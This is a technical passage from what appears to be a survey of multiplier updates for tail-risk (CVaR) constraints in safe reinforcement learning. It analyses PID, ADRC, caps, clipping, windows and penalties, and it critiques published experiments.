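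The integral can compensate for this penalty if the correct λ is larger than the penalty, because I settles at a lower value and the average estimate still equals the limit. If the correct λ is smaller, such as 0.2, the integral reaches zero and λ stays too high, which makes the policy more cautious than necessary. The proportional term then lowers λ, but only because the cost has fallen below the limit. The penalty also grows with the noise, so a riskier policy or a smaller batch raises λ even when the true cost has no trend.

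Stooke and colleagues average with a weight of 0.9 and compare values 15 rounds apart, which cuts the spurious increase from 0.56σ to about 0.12σ. This also multiplies the contribution of a steady trend by 15, because the difference covers 15 rounds. However, it adds a delay of about 16 rounds, and the controller can miss fast cycles. On a 14-round cycle, values 15 rounds apart are at nearly the same point in the cycle, so the smoothed difference shows only about a tenth of the swing.

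### The integral removes the error in the estimate

The integral term brings the average CVaR estimate to the limit whatever the proportional and derivative gains are, so tuning those gains does not remove the estimate's bias. A faster controller brings the estimate to the limit sooner, which can make a training log look safer even though the bias is unchanged.

The floor at zero causes small departures from this rule. When noise in the proportional term would push λ below zero, the floor discards part of the reduction, so the average λ is higher than the gains alone imply. The integral I then settles lower to compensate. If I is often at zero, it cannot compensate fully, and the average estimate falls below the limit. This can offset some of the bias, but the size of the offset depends on the noise, so a designer cannot rely on it.

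### Estimating the disturbance

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) treats everything that the controller does not model, including noise and changes in the policy, as one disturbance. An observer, a small running calculation, estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the controller subtracts it. Zhang and colleagues apply this to λ. Their update reduces to a PID rule with linked gains,

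K_P = k_ap + ω k_ad, K_I = ω k_ap, K_D = k_ad + ω,

where ω sets the observer's speed and k_ap and k_ad are the method's own gains. The algorithm listing gives K_D as ω + k_ap instead, which appears to be a slip. The update also replaces the fixed limit with a moving one, which starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d. Early signals are then small, which limits windup.

Zhang and colleagues varied k_ad over a hundredfold range on the racing-car goal task with a limit of 25. They used trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO.

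| Method | Episodes over the limit | Average excess | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADRC, k_ad = 1 | 28.6% | 6.2 | 20.2 |
| ADRC, k_ad = 0.1 | 38.3% | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| ADRC, k_ad = 0.01 | 39.1% | 5.8 | 23.3 |
| PID | 44.6% | 7.0 | 26.2 |
| Plain update | 87.3% | 37.4 | 61.5 |

They conclude that every tested value of k_ad clearly beats the other methods. The violation rates support this, but at k_ad = 0.1 the average excess is worse than PID's. The table also does not measure how sensitive an ordinary PID controller is to its derivative gain, because changing k_ad changes K_P as well as K_D, and they did not vary K_D in the PID baseline.

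The other gain, k_ap, mattered more. With PPO on the same task, raising it from 0.01 to 1 increased the share of episodes over the limit from 20 to 70 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for PID. At k_ap = 0.01 the average cost was 15.4, well below the limit of 25, so part of the improvement came from extra caution. If episode costs are exponentially distributed, a policy whose mean cost equals the limit exceeds it in 37 per cent of episodes, so a much lower rate need not be better. In a test on a hopping robot, the ADRC version of TRPO cut violations from 39 to 1 per cent but lowered the return from 1,448 to 1,081.

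In an ablation with PPO, the full method exceeded the limit in 33 per cent of episodes. Removing one of its two main parts, the moving limit, raised this to 65 per cent, and removing the other, the observer adjustment, raised it to 54 per cent. The moving limit therefore accounts for a large share of the benefit, and a designer could add it to a plain or PID update.

The moving limit starts with the slope of the cost curve, so an error in that slope shifts the limit. The shift is largest after 1/c rounds, where c sets how fast the limit tightens, and it then equals the error divided by 2.72c. In the exponential example, a slope calculated from two successive CVaR estimates has an error of about 10.8, so at c = 0.1 the limit could be about 40 too high or too low after ten rounds. Starting the moving limit with a slope of zero would avoid this.

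The observer's speed ω depends on a lower bound that Zhang and colleagues estimate from the largest ratio of changes in the cost's acceleration to changes in the cost. This ratio can be huge when two successive cost estimates are nearly equal. If two batches in a row contain no catastrophe, both CVaR estimates are zero, and so is the denominator. Unless an implementation excludes such rounds, one of them could set an extreme gain for the rest of training.

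### Choosing gains for a tail signal

The linear model depends on the gains only through k²K_P, k²K_I and k²K_D. Dividing all three gains by k² therefore restores the behaviour a designer tuned for mean cost, apart from the larger relative noise of the CVaR estimate. In the exponential example, K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01 become 0.0092 and 0.00092, which reduces the PI controller's fluctuation from 31 to 4 per cent of the true CVaR. The slope of estimated CVaR against mean cost over many past rounds gives a rough value for k, though k will change if the policy learns to avoid particular kinds of bad episode.

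Scaling the cost gradient can remove part of this correction. Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to its own. In their tests, this made the learning curves nearly identical when rewards were scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. With a tail constraint, the scaling would also offset the larger size of the tail gradient, so the gains would need to be divided by k rather than k². But a gradient from three episodes is mostly noise, which inflates its measured size and so weakens the part of the update that reduces cost. If no episode exceeds the threshold, the ratio is undefined.

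The friction a can be estimated from the cycles in a training run with the plain update. If each cycle's swing is a fraction r of the previous one and a cycle lasts T rounds, then a ≈ −2 ln(r)/T. For example, if the swings halve with each 50-round cycle, a is about 0.028, and with K_I = 0.001, K_P should stay below 0.036. If no cycles are visible, a proportional term offers little benefit and can easily add noise.

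Libraries also differ in how they apply the three terms. The rule of Stooke and colleagues computes λ afresh each round, but the variant by Hou and colleagues adds the terms to the previous λ, so the proportional term acts as the plain update and the integral term sums the error twice. In the linear model, this variant is stable only if K_P is greater than K_I/a, the opposite of the condition for low noise in the standard form. Copying gains from one form to the other can therefore make a stable controller oscillate with growing amplitude.

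## Lower bounds, caps, clipping and smoothing

Most implementations safeguard the multiplier update by keeping λ between zero and a cap, clipping the penalty in the policy loss, smoothing the CVaR estimate, or passing each step through an optimiser such as Adam. Each safeguard behaves differently when the estimate is noisy and skewed.

### The floor at zero turns noise into a penalty

Suppose the policy with the highest return already meets the limit d, and the average CVaR estimate is s below it. The correct multiplier is then zero. Noise still raises λ in some rounds, and the floor at zero prevents offsetting decreases below zero, so the average λ is positive.

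Let Z be the signal, with mean −s and standard deviation σ, and let U be the amount the floor adds back when an update would make λ negative:

λ_new = λ + K_I Z + U.

In every round either U or λ_new is zero. Moving U to the left and squaring therefore gives

λ_new² + U² = λ² + 2K_I λZ + K_I² Z².

In the long run the average of λ² stops changing. If the policy is fixed, Z is independent of λ, so

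E[λ] = K_I(σ² + s²)/(2s) − E[U²]/(2K_I s).

Because λ has no trend, the floor must add back K_I s per round on average, so E[U²] is at least K_I² s². Hence

E[λ] ≤ K_I σ²/(2s).

The bound is close to the true average when the slack s is small compared with the noise. The table shows the bound for exponential costs with mean 10, using 30 episodes per round. The last column gives λ times k, because a unit of λ affects the policy k times as strongly when it weights CVaR.

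| Signal | Gain K_I | Slack s | Noise σ | Bound on average λ | Push on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.02 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| CVaR, same slack | 0.02 | 1 | 7.6 | 0.58 | 1.9 |
| CVaR, same percentage slack | 0.02 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| CVaR, same percentage slack, gain divided by k² | 0.0018 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 0.016 | 0.054 |

With the same slack and gain, the noise penalty is 17.5 times larger for CVaR. Most of the difference disappears when the slack and gain are scaled to the signal.

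A real policy responds to the penalty by becoming more cautious, which widens the slack and lowers λ. In the linear model with a = 0.3, this feedback reduces the second row's λ from 0.58 to roughly 0.1, but the policy's mean cost ends up about one unit lower than necessary. Sorting bias also reduces the penalty, because it inflates the estimated slack. A true slack of 1 is estimated as 2.4, which lowers the bound to 0.24.

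Rare catastrophes produce a larger effect. If 0.5 per cent of episodes have a cost of 250 and the rest have a cost of zero, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 12.5, which is half the limit if the limit is 25. With K_I = 0.02 and a fixed policy, the formulas above give an average λ between 0.70 and 0.83, although the correct value is zero.

### Why convergence proofs cap λ

The policy update multiplies a noisy cost gradient by λ, so the variance of the noise in the update grows with λ². Convergence proofs need this variance to stay bounded, and a cap on λ guarantees that. The proof in *PPO-EAL* assumes that projections keep both λ and the policy in bounded sets, but the published update of λ has only a floor at zero and no cap.

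The same proof assumes that gradient estimates are unbiased apart from a bounded error from PPO's approximations. Under this assumption, training reaches a neighbourhood of a solution, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the error. A sorted CVaR estimate would add another error of this kind.

To choose a cap, a designer needs an upper bound on the correct multiplier λ*. The standard bound uses a strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose cost is below the limit by some margin ξ > 0. Let R_safe be its mean return, R* the best return within the limit, and D(λ) the largest value of the Lagrangian at a given λ. If there is no duality gap, D(λ*) = R*. The safe policy is one candidate in that maximisation, so

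R* = D(λ*) ≥ R_safe + λ*ξ, which gives λ* ≤ (R* − R_safe)/ξ.

In the earlier example with F(c) = 10√c and d = 25, a policy with cost 16 has a return of 40. The bound is (50 − 40)/9 = 1.11, and the correct multiplier is 1.

### A cap that is too low

If the cap is below λ*, the signal stays positive on average, so λ stays near the cap and the violation continues. In the last example, a cap of 0.5 would leave the cost at four times the limit, as a fixed λ of 0.5 did.

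A cap slightly above λ* also causes trouble when the signal is noisy. The linear model gives

Var[λ] = (K_I σ²/2)(K_I/a + a/k²).

With a = 0.3 and K_I = 0.02, the standard deviation of λ is 0.11 for mean cost and 0.23 for CVaR. If the cap is only 0.23 above λ*, λ hits it in about one in six rounds under CVaR. Because the cap discards part of an increase each time, the average CVaR estimate settles above the cost limit.

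Dai and colleagues compared multiplier-based algorithms on a task where a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit. One baseline, FOCOPS, caps its multiplier. They report that the cap stopped the oscillation after about 200 rounds but made the limit harder to satisfy. But in their main results on the same task, FOCOPS finished with a mean cost of 100.0, under the limit of 103.1, so a cap can work when it is high enough. These runs constrained average cost, not CVaR.

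### Why the bound needs care for CVaR

The standard bound assumes no duality gap, but a CVaR constraint can create one. In the two-mode example, the safe mode has zero return and a CVaR of 0, so its margin is 50. The best permitted return is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5/50 = 0.01. The λ that minimises D is 0.1, ten times higher. If λ is capped at 0.01, the slope of the Lagrangian in p, 10 − 1000λ, is never negative. The policy can then move only towards the risky mode, where it ends with a CVaR of 100.

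A looser bound holds even when there is a duality gap. The minimum of D(λ) is at most D(0), which is the best return without any constraint, so that return can replace R*. This gives (10 − 0)/50 = 0.2.

The margin must also hold at the threshold ν that the algorithm is using. Chow and colleagues assume a policy with H(ν) strictly below the limit but do not specify for which ν. If ν is 60 and the limit is 50, H(ν) is at least 60 for every policy, so no policy is feasible and λ rises to whatever cap is set.

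Estimating the margin from samples adds another error. Suppose a cautious policy has exponential costs with a true CVaR of 28 against a limit of 33. The true margin is 5, but CVaR estimates from 30 episodes average 26.8, which gives a margin of 6.2 and a cap about a fifth too low. The estimates also have a standard deviation of 6.5, so a single batch is nearly useless for setting a cap.

### Clipping the penalty for the policy only

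*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* trains a walking robot to maximise mean return while keeping the mean of the worst fraction α of returns above a set level. It clips the tail penalty in the policy loss, but updates ν and the multiplier λ with the unclipped gradients and projects λ onto an interval from 0 to a maximum.

Clipping the signal for λ as well would be dangerous. In the earlier example with 2 per cent catastrophes, the signal averages about +25, but it is −25 in 55 per cent of rounds and at least 58 in the others. Clipping each signal to the range from −25 to 25 would lower the average to −2.3, and λ would drift towards zero even though the true CVaR is twice the limit.

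The clipped policy term uses the ratio r between the new and old probability of an action. Its value is

(λ/α) × average of min(r × shortfall, (1 + δ) × shortfall),

where the shortfall is how far a run's return is below ν, and δ is a small clipping threshold. Training minimises this term, so it lowers r for actions in bad runs. The min stops the gradient only when r rises above 1 + δ, and it never limits how far r can fall. The cost terms in Dai and colleagues and *PPO-EAL* use a max instead, which stops pushing once a costly action has become sufficiently less likely. Neither form limits the first gradient step, which is still proportional to the shortfall. If the quadruped code follows the printed formula, its clipping gives little protection against extreme runs.

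The method also cuts each run short and adds the critic's prediction of the remaining return. This avoids waiting for episodes to finish but hides tail risk after the cutoff, because the prediction is an average. If every robot faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 after the cutoff, an accurate prediction lowers each run's return by 10. The estimated tail loss at α = 0.1 is then 10 instead of 100.

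The required level follows a moving average that takes 30 per cent of its value from the current value-at-risk. The worst returns average less than the value-at-risk, so the constraint is violated whenever training levels off. For exponentially distributed costs with mean 10, the corresponding signal would be +10 in every round. λ therefore probably rises to its cap late in training and acts as a fixed penalty, which would make the cap an important setting.

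At α = 0.25, ten training runs learned more slowly than PPO at first and reached a similar return. CVaR-PPO was unstable and slower, but it lacked both the clipping and the critic's predictions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. In simulated tests with drifting sensor noise or delayed commands, policies trained at α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean and tail return. PPO was better on a steep incline and with altered motor gains.

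On a real robot, with 15 trials per setting, the success rates were:

| Terrain | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Grass with hidden obstacles | 85% | 60% | 55% |

The best tail-trained policy beat PPO by roughly two standard errors on each of the two harder terrains. These results support training on the tail but do not show whether λ was stable.

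### Sliding windows

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* updates λ with the CVaR of a sliding window of recent episode costs, while the policy's penalty comes from a learned cost critic. The algorithm keeps λ fixed for the first 100,000 steps and then updates it at every step. A 1,000-step episode adds only one cost to the window, so about 1,000 consecutive updates use the same CVaR estimate, and λ's gain per episode is about 1,000 times its learning rate.

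The paper proves that, when αN is a whole number, the CVaR signal exceeds the mean signal from the same window by (1 − α) × (tail mean − mean of the other episodes). Much of that gap comes from applying the same limit to a stricter measure, as in the ten-episode example in the first section, so the gap is not evidence of better control.

On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, α = 0.5 and five seeds, the method had the lowest or joint-lowest mean cost on seven. The results do not include CVaR, but CVaR at α = 0.5 cannot exceed twice the mean. Seven tasks had a mean cost of at most 10.07, so CVaR over their evaluation episodes must have been within the limit. The other three had mean costs of 12.5, 16.9 and 19.2, so their CVaR could have been above or below the limit. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1, every method stayed above the limit. If no policy can meet the limit,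 λ has no finite correct value and keeps rising.

Jung and colleagues update the multiplier λ using a quantile of 100 episode costs, with a gain of 0.1. They collect 12,000 steps per round, or about 12 full episodes, so the 100 episodes come from about eight rounds unless they update λ only after collecting 100 new episodes.

### How long should the window be?

When each CVaR estimate uses a window of the last W rounds, each batch influences W successive updates, with about 1/W of its usual weight in each. Its total effect on λ is about the same, so the window makes each estimate steadier without reducing the noise that λ accumulates, and its main benefit is lower bias in the estimates.

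The cost is delay. The average age of the data is τ = (W − 1)/2 rounds, and the signal is roughly k(x − τ dx/dt) instead of kx. Substituting this into the linear model reduces the friction from a to

a − K_I k² τ.

The linear model gives the following results for exponential costs with mean 10, using 30 episodes per round, a = 0.3 and a gain divided by k². The last column includes both the delay and the noise reduction from averaging.

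| Rounds in window | Episodes | Average age in rounds | Noise in one estimate | Excess of true CVaR over the limit | Lasting standard deviation of true CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 7.6 | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 90 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 300 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 900 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 0.2% | 2.0 |

Smoothing over three to ten rounds removes most of the bias and adds little fluctuation. But with the unscaled gain of 0.02, the damping is almost gone at four rounds, and cycles grow at five.

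These limits depend on how strongly the policy responds to λ. With the example's constants, the gain and window that Jung and colleagues used would cause growing cycles, but their algorithm held the violation rate close to its target. Their policies probably responded less strongly to λ than in the example.

A windowed CVaR estimate also responds faster to rising costs than to falling ones. Suppose the mean cost drops from 20 to 10 and half the window still holds old data. The window's mean cost is 15, but its CVaR is 53.9, which is 63 per cent of the way from the new value of 33.0 to the old value of 66.1. If the mean cost had risen from 10 to 20 instead, the same mixture would put the estimate 63 per cent of the way to the new value. This asymmetry favours safety but prolongs overshoot after a violation ends.

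The benefit is larger for rare catastrophes. If 2 per cent of episodes are catastrophic, only 0.2 per cent of 300-episode windows contain no catastrophe, so the window prevents most of the empty-batch collapses described earlier.

### Adam and skewed signals

Adam divides an average of recent signals by their typical size and multiplies the result by a learning rate η, so multiplying all costs by ten leaves the steps in λ unchanged. By default, the average of the signals keeps 90 per cent of its old value each round. The typical size is computed from an average of squared signals, which keeps 99.9 per cent.

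In the example with 2 per cent catastrophes, the root mean square of the signal is 67.5. At a learning rate of 0.035, which Spoor and colleagues used for their plain update, the effective gain is 0.035/67.5, or about 0.0005. An empty batch eventually lowers λ by 0.013, compared with 0.5 at a gain of 0.02. λ would therefore take about 150 empty batches to fall from 2 to zero, instead of four. Because the average signal is about 25, λ would also need about 150 rounds to climb from zero to 2.

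Because the average of squares changes slowly, Adam barely alters the level at which a skewed signal settles. With a much shorter memory, every step would be close to η or −η, so λ would depend on how often the estimate exceeds the limit but not on the size of the excess. In this example, λ would drift to zero because 55 per cent of batches are empty.

Averaging the signals causes a separate delay. If training starts with ten rounds at a signal of 75 and the signal then drops to −15, the average stays positive for another 13 rounds, so λ keeps rising after the violation has ended. Over those 13 rounds it gains about half as much as it did during the violation. Sohrabi and colleagues' result on momentum predicts this loss of damping.

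### Quadratic penalties

In the quadratic-penalty method of Dai and colleagues, the cost weight in the policy update is

max(0, λ + c × signal),

where c is the penalty strength. The weight can be positive before the limit is broken, because λ contributes to it. After the policy step, λ moves to the same value, calculated from the measured cost.

At the start of a policy update, this weight equals the λ that a plain multiplier update with K_I = c would produce from the same batch, so the penalty removes one round of delay. During the policy update, the algorithm recalculates the violation as the policy changes, so the weight falls as the predicted cost falls. This discourages a single policy update from overcorrecting.

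The algorithm multiplies c by a constant factor whenever a measure of the violation exceeds 1/c, and it never lowers c. Noise can trigger this rule even when the policy is exactly at the limit. If c = 1 and λ is above 1, any estimation error larger than 1 in either direction raises c. With 30 episodes whose costs are exponentially distributed, this happens in roughly 90 per cent of rounds for CVaR and 60 per cent for mean cost. Raising c increases the response to later errors, so a CVaR version would need a fixed c or a threshold that accounts for the noise.

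On seven of the eight tasks that constrained mean cost, the method had the highest or joint-highest return among algorithms that kept within the limit, although many of the confidence intervals overlapped.

The theoretical objective in *PPO-EAL* penalises only positive violations. If the estimate has Gaussian errors and the policy is at the limit, the penalty adds an average of 0.4cσ to the cost weight, which is 3.0c for CVaR and 0.7c for mean cost in the running example. The integral can lower λ to compensate only if the correct λ is large enough. The printed training loss squares PPO's estimate of the change in cost and omits the distance from the limit, so it may penalise a cost increase even when the policy is safe.

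The multiplier update in *PPO-EAL* adds K_I × signal and a second term, k_d × (new cost − old cost). Over successive rounds, the cost changes sum to the latest cost minus the first, so the second term contributes k_d × the current cost plus a constant. While the multiplier stays above its floor, the update is therefore PI control with K_P = k_d, although the paper describes it as momentum. For a tail signal, k_d should stay below K_I/a and shrink with k² like the other gains.

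The abstract reports better reward and more precise constraint satisfaction than other first-order methods on balancing, reaching and walking tasks. It also reports that a policy trained in simulation assembled gears on a real robot with lower peak contact force. All of these results concern expected cost.

A quadratic penalty can also remove the duality gap that CVaR creates. In the two-mode example with λ = 0.01, the Lagrangian is 9.5 at p = 1 and 0.5 at the best permitted policy, p = 0.05. The penalty subtracts (c/2) × 50² = 1250c at p = 1 and nothing at p = 0.05. Any c above 0.0072 makes p = 0.05 better than p = 1, and in Dai and colleagues' version p = 0.05 becomes the unique best choice. Training must still start below p = 0.1, because above it CVaR is constant at 100 and the quadratic penalty has no gradient either.

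## Do updates built for average cost carry over to tail constraints?

A designer with a working PPO-Lagrangian might hope to feed it a CVaR estimate instead of the mean cost and leave the rest alone. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, built a baseline in this way and state that the algorithm needs no other change. The case for doing so rests on five claims:

1. The feedback loop has the same form for CVaR as for mean cost.
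2. The noise in each estimate is small beside the trend in the signal.
3. The estimate is right on average.
4. Raising λ always lowers the constrained quantity.
5. Some value of λ makes the best policy meet the limit.

### The loop has the same form but not the same gains

The feedback loop is the same for average-cost and tail constraints. λ adds up the gap between an estimate and a limit, and the policy responds to λ. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* relies on this when it uses PPO as a black box. PPO updates the policy while λ and the threshold ν stay fixed, and then λ and ν are each updated with a single gradient step.

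The sensitivity of the loop differs, however, because CVaR changes k times as much as mean cost when the policy changes. The linear model depends on the gains only through their product with k², so the gains can be corrected once, by dividing them by k², as long as k stays roughly constant during training. In the exponential example, this correction cut the fluctuation of the PI controller from 31 to 4 per cent of the true CVaR.

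### Noise beside the trend

Updates built for average cost carry over to tail constraints early in training, when the signal may be many times larger than the noise, but not near the limit. Suppose episode costs are exponential with mean 10 and each round has 30 episodes. With a limit of 9.1 on the mean, the policy is 10 per cent over, and the summed signal exceeds twice its standard deviation after about 16 rounds. With a limit of 30 on CVaR at α = 0.1, the policy is also 10 per cent over, but reaching the same threshold takes about 90 rounds. Noise alone would account for about 25 of these. The rest come from the low bias of the sorted estimate, which cuts the average signal from 3.0 to 1.6.

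Collecting more episodes reduces the noise. With 4,096 per round, as in the simulated car-following experiments of Peng and colleagues, the standard deviation of the CVaR estimate in this example would be 0.7, or 2 per cent of the true value. Collecting that many is practical with a fast simulator but not with a physical robot. Pooling the episodes of several rounds before sorting needs fewer new episodes per round and reduces both the noise and the bias, whereas averaging the estimates of several rounds reduces only the noise. Both methods delay the signal and can remove the damping that a proportional term was meant to add.

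### Bias and the tightened limit

This claim fails for the sorted estimate, whose low bias with 30 episodes per round left the true CVaR 4.5 per cent above the limit d in the exponential example and 11 per cent above it when each episode cost either 250 or nothing. No single reduction in d corrects both cases. The designer could measure how far the CVaR exceeds d on fresh episodes after training, lower d by that amount and train again. This works if the second policy has a similar cost distribution to the first.

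Tetteh and Fleming tested four settings of a multiplier driven by tail cost and five settings of a method that constrains CVaR state by state, using tightened limits on a button-pressing task. Their training curves for the four multiplier runs show return and mean cost, but mean cost cannot establish whether a tighter limit controlled the tail.

### Does a higher λ lower the tail?

It does if training finds the best policy for every λ. Let policy 1 be the best for λ₁ and policy 2 the best for a larger λ₂, with returns R₁ and R₂ and constrained costs c₁ and c₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own multiplier:

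R₁ − λ₁c₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁c₂ and R₂ − λ₂c₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂c₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(c₁ − c₂) ≥ 0, so c₂ ≤ c₁ when λ₂ > λ₁. The argument doesn't require c to be a mean, so it also holds for CVaR.

Average-cost and tail constraints behave differently in real training, which takes small gradient steps instead of finding the best policy each time. The sampled tail gradient vanishes when every episode in the tail is a catastrophe of equal cost, and λ can then rise without effect. A learned cost critic can replace the sampled gradient and supply one in every round, but an ordinary critic predicts mean cost, so its gradient may reduce the cost of ordinary episodes without improving the worst ones. Return capping and a fixed threshold address the vanishing gradient more directly, though both change the policy update.

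### Does a suitable λ exist?

A suitable λ exists under mild conditions when the limit is on mean cost, but it may not exist when the limit is on CVaR, as in the two-mode example, where the duality gap was 4.5. The best counterargument is that a local solution is enough. Chow and colleagues prove no more than that, and practical algorithms rarely come with stronger guarantees. In the two-mode example, however, training could leave the neighbourhood of the local solution.

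Researchers also disagree about what the policy needs to observe. Chow and colleagues cite work by Ott and by Bäuerle and Ott as showing that a CVaR-constrained problem has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the time step, the current state and the cost accumulated so far. Sootla and colleagues read the same work as covering only problems without a constraint, and think the constrained case may still be open. The two-mode example supports their doubt. A deterministic policy must always choose the safe mode, which returns 0, or always choose the risky one, which breaks the limit. Choosing the risky mode in 5 per cent of episodes returns 0.5 on average and satisfies the limit. Tracking accumulated cost would not help, because the policy chooses at the start of the episode, when that cost is zero. The result might still hold in tasks where the starting state is random enough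 for a deterministic policy to imitate a random choice.

The available remedies are a fixed threshold, a search over thresholds and a quadratic penalty, none of which the mean-cost algorithm needed.

### The Sauté RL comparison

Sootla and colleagues designed a method to keep every episode within the limit. It gives the policy the remaining cost budget as an extra input and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. They compared it with several versions of TRPO, including one that used the plain update with mean cost, one that used a PI controller with mean cost, and one that used the plain update with a CVaR estimate at α = 0.01.

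The table shows results from training data on two tasks. In Reacher, a simulated arm must reach a target near an unsafe region. In Car Goal, a simulated car drives to a goal beside a hazard. The 99 per cent columns give the cost that 1 per cent of episodes exceed.

| Method | Reacher, mean cost | Reacher, 99% | Car Goal, mean cost | Car Goal, 99% | Car Goal, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a limit | 18.15 | 19.4 | 19.88 | 68 | 2.96 |
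| Plain update, mean cost | 6.44 | 14.9 | 16.65 | 64 | 2.91 |
| PI update, mean cost | 5.68 | 10.9 | 13.72 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Plain update, CVaR | 7.81 | 17.4 | 1.02 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Remaining budget as input | 4.51 | 9.1 | 0.22 | 0 | 2.81 |

On Car Goal, the CVaR signal seems to do far better than either mean-cost update, with a small loss of return, but the limits explain much of this. Sootla and colleagues set the limit to the average cost of TRPO without a constraint. They report 20 for a similar task with a simpler robot, and the same rule gives about 19.9 for the car. The unconstrained policy therefore already met the mean limit, so the correct λ for mean cost was close to zero and the plain and PI updates had almost no violation to correct. The CVaR version applied the same number to the worst 1 per cent of episodes, where it was a severe limit.

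The CVaR version also violated its own constraint. Its 99 per cent quantile was 39, and CVaR is never below the value-at-risk, so its CVaR at α = 0.01 was at least 39, about twice the limit. These figures come from training, so they may include results from earlier, worse policies.

On Reacher, where the cost limit was 10 and the unconstrained cost was 18, the CVaR version had a higher mean cost and a higher 99 per cent quantile than both mean-cost updates. Sootla and colleagues report that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task, so the ranking is weak evidence.

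The PI controller used K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, and the default step size for λ in the plain versions was 0.05. After considerable tuning, Sootla and colleagues found that the controller was steadier during training but performed no better at the end. On Car Goal, it lowered the mean from 16.65 to 13.72 but raised the 99 per cent quantile from 64 to 83.

The printed CVaR estimator is also undefined for small samples. It averages the highest n − q of n sampled costs, where q is n(1 − α) rounded up. With α = 0.01 and fewer than 100 samples, n − q is zero and the formula divides by zero. The settings list 1,000 samples per round. If these are time steps, a round would normally contain far fewer than 100 episodes, and the code must have used a different formula.

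The experiment therefore compares a loose limit on the mean with a strict limit on the tail. No version combines a CVaR signal with the PI controller, and the tables do not include λ.

### A milder tail

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) provides better evidence that updates built for average cost carry over to tail constraints. It compares PPO-Lagrangian with a version of PPO that constrains CVaR at α = 0.5, using the Gaussian formula. The CVaR version performed better and had a lower cost in both test environments.

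At α = 0.5 the formula is the mean plus 0.8 standard deviations. For 30 episodes with exponentially distributed costs, the noise in this estimate is about 20 per cent of its value, against 18 per cent for the mean cost. This is the easiest case for carrying over an update built for average cost, because the estimate is almost as steady as the mean cost estimate.

PPO-Lagrangian must have finished short of its own optimum, because the return was higher under the stricter CVaR limit. Every policy that keeps the mean cost plus 0.8 standard deviations below the limit also keeps the mean below it, so the best return under the CVaR limit cannot exceed the best return under the average-cost limit. The difference in return could come from λ, the policy update or the length of training, and comparing the final policies does not separate these causes.

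### BCPPO and its 175 runs

The BCPPO study by Hou and colleagues is the largest recent comparison that measures tail costs, with five tasks, seven algorithms and five seeds per combination. BCPPO trains five cost critics and penalizes actions on which they disagree strongly. Its PID controller updates λ from the mean cost. The penalty is part of the cost term that λ multiplies, so it has no effect when λ is zero.

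PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the limit into each trust-region step, came from the OmniSafe library. Hou and colleagues wrote the other baselines: a PPO that weights the highest-cost rollouts, a PPO with a quantile cost critic and a reproduction of WCSAC. All runs used an artificial cost that combines a small penalty for large actions with a spike of 5 or 10 whenever the observation vector is unusually large. The next table gives five-seed averages on two navigation tasks with a mean limit of 0.65 per step.

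| Method | Button return | Button CVaR | Push return | Push CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 15.3 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| PPO weighting the costliest rollouts | 14.2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| PPO with a quantile critic | 18.6 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.8 | 1.35 | 0.41 | 1.33 |
| CPO | 20.4 | 1.46 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| FOCOPS | 10.0 | 2.46 | −0.29 | 6.20 |
| WCSAC, reproduced | −4.8 | 1.38 | −2.25 | 1.08 |

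No comparator had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO in any task. BCPPO was at least as good on both measures in 13 of the 30 comparator-task pairings, and the other 17 were trade-offs. The 95 per cent intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures in only three pairings. Hou and colleagues do not claim that BCPPO is generally superior.

These results provide little evidence about multiplier updates, as the four-legged Ant task shows. Its mean limit was 3.4 per step and PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 0.48, so the limit did not matter. BCPPO had a positive λ in only 0.1 per cent of updates, yet its return was 1,287, compared with 3,943 for PPO-Lagrangian. The other two PPO variants written by Hou and colleagues scored 797 and 910, while the three OmniSafe algorithms scored between 3,792 and 4,574. Because λ was near zero, the gap most likely comes from differences in code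 and training settings between the two groups. Those differences affect every comparison between BCPPO's PID controller and PPO-Lagrangian's plain update.

Hou and colleagues add that their runs of the other two PPO variants mix two sets of optimiser settings on the button and push tasks. They also say that they did not retune the controllers together or try other limits.

Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the limit on mean cost but had a measured CVaR above that same limit. Even a well-designed update cannot correct those policies if its only signal is mean cost.

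### Switching between reward and cost

An algorithm can avoid updating λ altogether. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Oriented Cross-System Design for Timely and Accurate Modeling in the Metaverse*, trained a policy that decides which joint angles of a robot arm to transmit, so that a digital copy can follow the arm. The reward is the saving in data packets and the cost is the copy's error. Each round works as follows:

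1. A critic predicts the long-term cost of the sampled actions.
2. The algorithm takes 500 gradient steps on ν to estimate the CVaR of those predictions at α = 0.05.
3. If the estimate is within the limit, one PPO step raises the reward. Otherwise, one PPO step lowers the cost.

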